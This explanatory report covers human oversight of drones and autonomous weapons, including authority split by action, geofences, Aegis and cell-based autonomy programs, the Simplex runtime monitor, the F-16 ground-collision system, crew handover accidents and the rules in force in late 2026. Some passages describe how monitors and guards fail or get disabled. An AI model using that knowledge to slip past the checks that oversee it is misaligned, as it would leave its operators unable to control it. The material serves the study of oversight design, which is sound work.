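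In this example, the new display makes the operators more accurate. But it also makes them less useful as an independent check on the software, because it shows them information the developers chose for getting them to agree with it. If the object one day really were a school bus, the operator might have no way to tell. This kind of display is a good aid if the software is reliable in the conditions where people use it, and someone other than the operator has to establish that.

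Designers can also slow the vehicle down when a decision needs judgment. The robot in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) uses a vision-language model, an AI that can interpret pictures and text, to judge where it can safely go. Each judgment takes about three seconds, so the designers limited the robot to 0.35 meters per second. At that speed, it needs more than eleven seconds to reach an obstacle four meters away, which is enough time for three judgments. Slowing down could also give a human operator time to judge. A drone could fly at 9.5 meters per second over open ground and hover when it needs a decision from its operator, though hovering would use some battery charge.

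Hovering only helps if nothing is moving toward the drone. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) derives safe speeds for robots among moving obstacles, and finds that the limit can fall to zero if the obstacles may move too fast. Even a stationary robot can be hit. Similarly, slowing a ship doesn't give its crew more time to think about an incoming missile, so they have to decide before the attack what the ship's defenses may do without them.

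## Deciding which loops keep a human

A ship's crew can decide before an attack, when there is time to think, what the ship's defenses may do on their own, and leave the fast decision to the machine. Designers, commanders and lawmakers have to make a similar choice for every loop in an unmanned vehicle. They have tried several arrangements, and most real systems use more than one.

### Authority that depends on the action

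Marra and McNeil would divide authority according to what a loop does at the end of each cycle. A drone could complete a loop alone if the loop only moved it through empty airspace. If the result affected people, a human would have to approve it or be able to veto it. In their example, a police drone could fly to the highway by itself but would need an officer's permission to follow a car or disable it.

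The main advantage is that people can spend their time on the decisions that matter most. Suppose the drone makes a thousand decisions about its route during a mission and three about drivers. At six seconds each, an officer would need about 100 minutes to approve them all. If only the three decisions about drivers need approval, the officer can spend a minute on each and finish in three minutes.

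Lawmakers could list the actions that always need a human. Marra and McNeil also suggest tying the requirement to other factors, such as how many alternative actions the software rejected before choosing one. That number is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a route planner may reject thousands of nearly identical routes. It would be more useful to know whether the second-best option was almost as good as the best.

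A rule can also apply to one stage of a loop. It could protect privacy by limiting how long a drone may watch a place, or make a risky action more accurate by requiring the drone to gather information for longer before acting. These aims conflict, because the drone has to watch a driver more to be surer about them.

If lawmakers mainly want someone to be accountable, they could require a person to sign off on every use of force. Or they could let the machine decide without a human in the loop, as long as a particular person answers for its mistakes.

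One weakness of authority by action is that the drone's software has to recognize when the airspace is empty or an action affects someone. If the mapping loop misses a person, the drone will treat a dangerous action as harmless and act without human permission. The flight loops can also fail over a crowd while the navigation loop is only directing travel. A veto is worth little without time to use it, as the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq showed.

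### Limits set before departure

A person who can't take part in a fast decision can still restrict it in advance. The farmer does this by drawing the edge of the field on the tablet. If the software treats that edge as a geofence, a boundary the drone may not cross, it keeps comparing the drone's estimated position with the boundary and stops the drone or turns it back before it crosses. This works without a radio link and at any speed the software can handle.

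However, if the position estimate has drifted, the drone may be over the neighbor's land while its software still places it inside the fence. A fence can also be out of date, or block a flight that everyone wants, such as a rescue near an airport.

In January 2025, the drone manufacturer DJI stopped blocking flights in restricted zones in the United States and began warning pilots instead. A pilot can dismiss the warning and fly on. The change returned the decision to enter a zone to all pilots, including those for whom DJI had created the block.

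Commanders of the US Navy's Aegis warships choose among prepared programs instead of approving every interception, Michael Carey explains in his August 2026 article for the Lieber Institute. The programs allow different degrees of autonomy for different threats, and the ship's system carries out the chosen one. A program, as Carey uses the term, specifies which kinds of target a system may attack, under what rules, and how independently. The commander chooses at human speed and the choice is recorded, so an investigator can later ask whether it was sensible.

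Carey doubts that this is enough for attack drones. A warship moves slowly, mostly defends itself and has many people aboard for each weapon. A drone may cross a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy territory in one flight, and no single program suits all three. If the commander picks the most cautious program, the drone loses most of the benefit of autonomy. Changing the program during the flight requires a radio link, which the enemy may be jamming.

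Carey therefore wants the program to depend on place and time. Commanders would divide the battlefield into cells, classify the risk in each, and set the maximum autonomy a drone may use there during a given period. Each type of drone would have a certified rating for each program. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a drone with a suitable rating could choose and attack a defined kind of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a drone with a higher rating could do so, and any other would need direct human control.

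The drone would load all this before launch and change programs when it crossed a line on the map or when a period ended. It would need only its own navigation and clock, so jamming wouldn't stop it. Once a period ran out, it would switch to its most restrictive program until it received a new classification.

Militaries already use maps in this way. A "kill box," for instance, is an area where a commander permits certain attacks for a limited time. The proposal would also assign each such area a degree of autonomy. If an attack went wrong, investigators could ask who had classified the cell, on what information, and whether the drone's rating was justified.

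The drone still has to determine which cell it is in. Carey accepts that navigation drifts without outside signals, and would not certify a drone for a cell if the drone's position was too uncertain. That rule could exclude many drones. The winner of the German competition drifted by more than the width of many streets on its worst flight.

The classifications also have to stay correct as the battle moves, which Carey calls "the real work." A civilian car traveling at 15 meters per second crosses a one-kilometer-wide cell in 67 seconds. If the commander classified the cell as empty for half an hour, the classification can become wrong almost at once, and the drone may return to its most restrictive program up to half an hour too late. The commander could revoke the classification, but a drone without a link would not receive the change.

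Shorter periods reduce this risk but create more work. With 100 cells and a ten-minute limit, someone has to renew a classification every six seconds. Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome machine-drafted maps, as long as humans make the final decisions. But a human who confirms a cell every six seconds has the same problem as one who approves a target every six seconds. The proposal works best where little changes, such as at sea or around a fixed position that civilians left long ago.

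### Automatic guards on fast loops

Limits set in advance can fail if the software meant to stay within them has a fault. A racing drone's neural network may send 500 motor commands a second, and engineers can't test it in every situation. With runtime assurance, the complex controller flies the drone, but a simple, thoroughly checked one can take over. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s.

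A third program, the monitor, decides which of the two is in control. In every cycle, it goes through these steps:

1. It takes the command that the complex controller proposes.
2. It predicts where the vehicle could be one cycle later.
3. It checks whether the simple controller could still keep the vehicle safe from there.
4. If so, it lets the command through. If not, it hands control to the simple controller.

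Suppose a drone is flying toward a wall at speed v, and the simple controller does nothing but brake at a deceleration b. The monitor runs every Δt seconds, and in that time the complex controller could at worst accelerate the drone at a. The monitor lets the complex controller continue only if the distance d to the wall satisfies

d ≥ v · Δt + ½ · a · Δt² + (v + a · Δt)² / (2b) + m

The first two terms are the distance the drone covers during the cycle, and the third is the braking distance afterward. The margin m allows for position errors and for the time the drone takes to tilt back. At 10 meters per second, with a cycle of 0.1 seconds, accelerations of 5 meters per second squared and a margin of 3 meters, the simple controller takes over when the drone is 15 meters from the wall. At 5 meters per second, it takes over at 6.6 meters.

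Engineers need to prove only that the monitor, the switch and a controller that just brakes are safe, which is far easier than proving that the neural network is safe. No human could do the monitor's job, because it may have to intervene in the time between two motor commands.

The proof assumes that the monitor has the drone's correct position. If the monitor uses the same faulty position estimate as the complex controller, both will be wrong. A safe action must also still be available. A quadcopter can usually stop and hover, but a plane can't, so its simple controller needs enough room to circle. Two guards may also conflict, for example if one commands a climb to avoid the ground while the other commands a descent to avoid another aircraft. And a guard that steps in too often tempts people to disable it, as the Watchkeeper crew did with a protection that gave false warnings in cloud.

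The best-known guard of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began to install in its manned F-16 fighters in 2014. It continually predicts the path the plane would follow if it pulled up now and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It waits until an alert pilot would already have acted, so it seldom interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose.

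A warning sound might not be enough. In a simplified calculation, an F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 250 meters per second loses about 470 meters of height during such a pull-up, plus another 350 meters beforehand if the pilot takes two seconds to respond. A pilot who has fainted doesn't respond at all. In 2016, a student flying over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the plane out of its dive. By 2019, the system's developers credited it with saving eight pilots in seven incidents, and the total has grown since.

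Here the human flies while the computer monitors and can intervene, which reverses their usual roles. The pilot can override the system, but the system is valuable because it can act when the pilot can't.

In the F-16's system, "don't hit the ground" becomes a distance that software can calculate many times a second. Engineers have no such formula for whether a truck is carrying soldiers or farm workers. They can guard the flight loops and parts of the navigation loop this way, but most mission decisions need another arrangement.

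### Dividing the loops among several people

An employer can also keep humans in more loops by hiring more operators. In the earlier example, one drone's four slow displays took 98 percent of an operator's time. If one person takes the route and the map, and another takes the camera and the health display, each is busy about half the time.

But every request for a change of route takes up both people's time. If they talk twice a minute for five seconds each time, the talking takes 17 percent of each person's time and brings their total workload to about two-thirds of it. If they talk four times a minute, both are busy more than 80 percent of the time, which is above the 70 percent at which performance tends to suffer. Larger crews have more possible conversations, since four people form six pairs and two people form only one.

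Confusion about who controls what can be more dangerous than lost time. In April 2006, a Predator B drone was patrolling the border near Nogales, Arizona, when the pilot's console locked up. The pilot switched control to the camera operator's console without first matching its controls to those of the old one, so a lever on it was set to cut off the engine's fuel. The engine stopped and the drone crashed.

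*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) recounts a similar case on a crewed ship, the US destroyer John S. McCain, which collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017. The collision killed ten sailors. The ship's touch-screen system allowed several stations to steer, and in the backup mode the crew was using, any station could take control without the agreement of the one that had it. Steering passed accidentally from the helm to another station, and the ship turned into the tanker's path while the confused crew tried to regain control.

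The Navy first blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the steering system had made their mistakes more likely. A crew that divides up a drone's loops needs a display that clearly shows who controls each one, and handovers that both people must confirm. Confirming takes a few seconds, so handing over during a fast emergency is usually a bad idea.

### Should anyone still talk about "the loop"?

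Some specialists think the phrase "human in the loop" does more harm than good. A 2024 article in the magazine Providence explains why, using the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. A fighter pilot finds an aircraft on radar, decides it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a region of the sky, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and calculates how to hit it. The human is in the loop if the loop includes the decision to fire, but not if it covers only the missile's steering.

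The article also objects that the phrase implies starting with the machine's task and then finding a place for the human. It argues that designers should start with the human's task and ask where a machine can help, because people fight wars for human purposes.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, adds that the phrase "in the loop" sets no standard for what the human has to do. An operator who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on is in the loop, and so is one who has fallen asleep. A law review article that DiNapoli cites found nine roles for such humans. Some correct the machine's errors, while others are a "warm body" there mainly to preserve a job. The phrase also draws attention to the operator and away from the people who designed and tested the system, as happened in the Navy's first account of the McCain collision.

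DiNapoli proposes that the Pentagon drop the phrase and require "meaningful human control" whenever AI helps to find, choose or attack targets. DiNapoli considers control meaningful if a human keeps "the ability to understand and shape" the system's outcomes. People could exercise control by designing and testing the system, taking part in its operation, or supervising it. If they do less of one, they have to do more of the others.

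For example, DiNapoli would count someone supervising a swarm of drones as having control over it, even if they can't follow each drone, provided they get immediate reports, see when some drones are departing from the plan and can correct them.

The term "meaningful human control" entered the international debate in 2014, and governments have not agreed on a definition. DiNapoli compares proposals from four organizations. Three require that a human can intervene while the weapon is operating. DiNapoli does not require this, partly because many countries already use defensive weapons that act too fast for a human to intervene. The US Army's C-RAM, a gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, can fire without an operator's input. DiNapoli thinks humans may still control it meaningfully, because engineers programmed and tested its rules for firing.

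This makes the standard very broad. A thoroughly tested weapon might meet it with no human watching, and outsiders would find it difficult to judge whether the testing was thorough enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for a lack of control when a weapon selects and attacks targets.

Specifying which loop is meant resolves the objection about the missile without a new term. The pilot is unambiguously in the loop for choosing the target and out of the loop for steering the missile. The word "system" has a similar problem, because someone still has to decide whether the missile's system includes the pilot's radar and the engineers who programmed the missile.

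One of DiNapoli's examples also shows why it helps to be specific about who controls each step. A commander orders a drone to attack a man in his thirties who is wearing a blue hat, and the drone kills a civilian. If several men nearby fit the description, the people who gave the order are mainly responsible. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the fault may lie with its developers. An investigator has to ask which step went wrong and who was in charge of it, so it is not enough to say that humans had control.

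But naming the loop doesn't ensure that the human can oversee it well. A rule that "a human is in the loop for choosing the target" would still allow an operator only two seconds and a blurred picture. A useful rule would also state what the human sees, how long they have, and what the machine does if they don't answer. For instance, a military could require that an operator have a live picture and at least thirty seconds to decide on each target, and that the drone hold its fire without approval. An inspector could test whether a drone meets these conditions much more easily than whether the operator's control was meaningful.

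### What the rules cover in December 2026

Governments regulate some loops closely and hardly mention others:

| Rule | Status | What it covers | What it requires of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 107, small drones | In force | The whole drone, whatever the software does | One pilot for each drone, unless the operator has a waiver |
| US Part 108, flights beyond the pilot's sight | Proposed | Mostly navigation and the flight loops | People supervise automated flights |
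| European Union drone rules | In force | The whole flight | In low-risk flights, the pilot must be able to intervene |
| US Directive 3000.09 | In force | Choosing and attacking targets | "Appropriate" human judgment over the use of force |
| UN text on autonomous weapons | Not binding | Identifying, choosing and attacking targets | Still under discussion |

Part 107 covers most commercial flights of drones under 55 pounds in the United States. Under the rule, nobody may fly, act as pilot in command of, or serve as visual observer for more than one drone at a time (eCFR, *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2016). An operator can apply for a waiver of this limit (FAA, *Part 107 Waivers*).

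The rule limits each person to one drone, regardless of which control loops are automated. A farmer supervising two survey drones that fly themselves breaks it, as does a pilot flying two by hand. The rule is easy to enforce, and it made sense when one drone could occupy a pilot fully. But the limit stays the same when a company automates navigation, even though the early experiments suggest that this most increases the number of vehicles one person can supervise.

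Other parts of the rule affect particular loops. The pilot in command has final authority over the flight and must be able to direct the drone to keep it within the rules, so the pilot is at least on the navigation loop. The pilot or an observer must also be able to see the drone throughout the flight, well enough to know its position, height, direction and tilt, but eCFR does not require anyone to control the tilt by hand. If the crew includes an observer, they must all stay in effective communication and coordinate their search for other aircraft, so the law requires some of the extra work that comes with dividing the loops.

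Part 108, a rule the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed in August 2025, would allow routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight. Congress gave the FAA until December 7, 2026, to issue the final rule, but the agency missed that deadline, according to Ryan's *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). On December 8, the rule was still under review at a White House office that had received it in July.

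The FAA's proposal would replace the pilot with two roles. Autonomy Global's *Introducing The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM to Unleash U.S. Drone Dominance* describes an operations supervisor, responsible for safety and following the rules, and flight coordinators. The coordinators would monitor flights where needed and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require an FAA pilot's certificate. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that coordinators would give high-level commands to automated systems instead of flying the drone directly.

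Industry groups objected that this would in effect rule out flying by hand. Their concern is reasonable for the rare cases where the automation is at fault and a skilled pilot is available. Most coordinators, though, would have little use for a joystick because of link delays and lack of practice.

The proposal would also change who has to avoid whom. Under Part 107, a small drone gives way to all other aircraft. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Part 108 would in some circumstances require a manned aircraft that isn't broadcasting its position to give way to the drone, with exceptions near airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. This would shift some of the job of avoiding collisions from the drone's navigation loop to the other aircraft's pilot, who may not be able to see a small drone in time. AOPA, a pilots' association,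 wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. The FAA reopened the question for public comment in January 2026.

The European Union sorts drone flights by risk into open, specific and certified categories. Its rules define an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene, which means the human is out of the loop for the whole flight. The rules do not allow such operations in the open category, which covers low-risk flights that need no permission in advance. For riskier flights in the specific category, an operator usually has to assess the danger and get an authorization. To fly without a pilot who can intervene, an operator therefore has to convince an authority that something else, such as an automatic guard, makes the flight safe enough.

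The European definition allows a great deal of automation. The farmer's survey counts as automatic rather than autonomous because the farmer can press the return button. But the definition does not specify how quickly a pilot must be able to intervene, or in which loop.

The main US rule for weapons is the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It covers any weapon that can select and attack targets on its own once activated, and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive doesn't define "appropriate," but it does require three senior officials to review such a weapon before formal development and again before forces receive it, as Providence explains. Some supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against very fast attacks are exempt from this review.

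The directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials often tell audiences that it does. It also doesn't cover unarmed drones, or software that helps to find targets but isn't part of a weapon. DiNapoli considers this a serious gap. Software that recommends thousands of targets may influence who dies as much as the weapon does. These exclusions leave the mission loop with a rule for its last stages and almost none for the earlier ones.

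International rules may eventually fill some of the gap. On September 4, 2026, a UN group of government experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. The description, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system." It doesn't mention the weapon's steering, map or route.

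Aurel Sari points out in the article that the description could include sensors and analysis software that are not weapons themselves, merely because they can contribute to an attack. But if a person quickly approves every recommendation, the arrangement might still fall outside the description, since a human has intervened and the description sets no minimum for how much the human has to do.

*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21, reported that language on human control had disappeared from the UN draft. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found the draft incomplete but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

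At the weapons conference in Geneva that ended on November 21, 2026, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations, but the conference did not agree to do so. It decides by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

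Governments have been most specific about nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, including actions that inform the decision. The promise therefore also applies to the people who tell a president whether an attack is real. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
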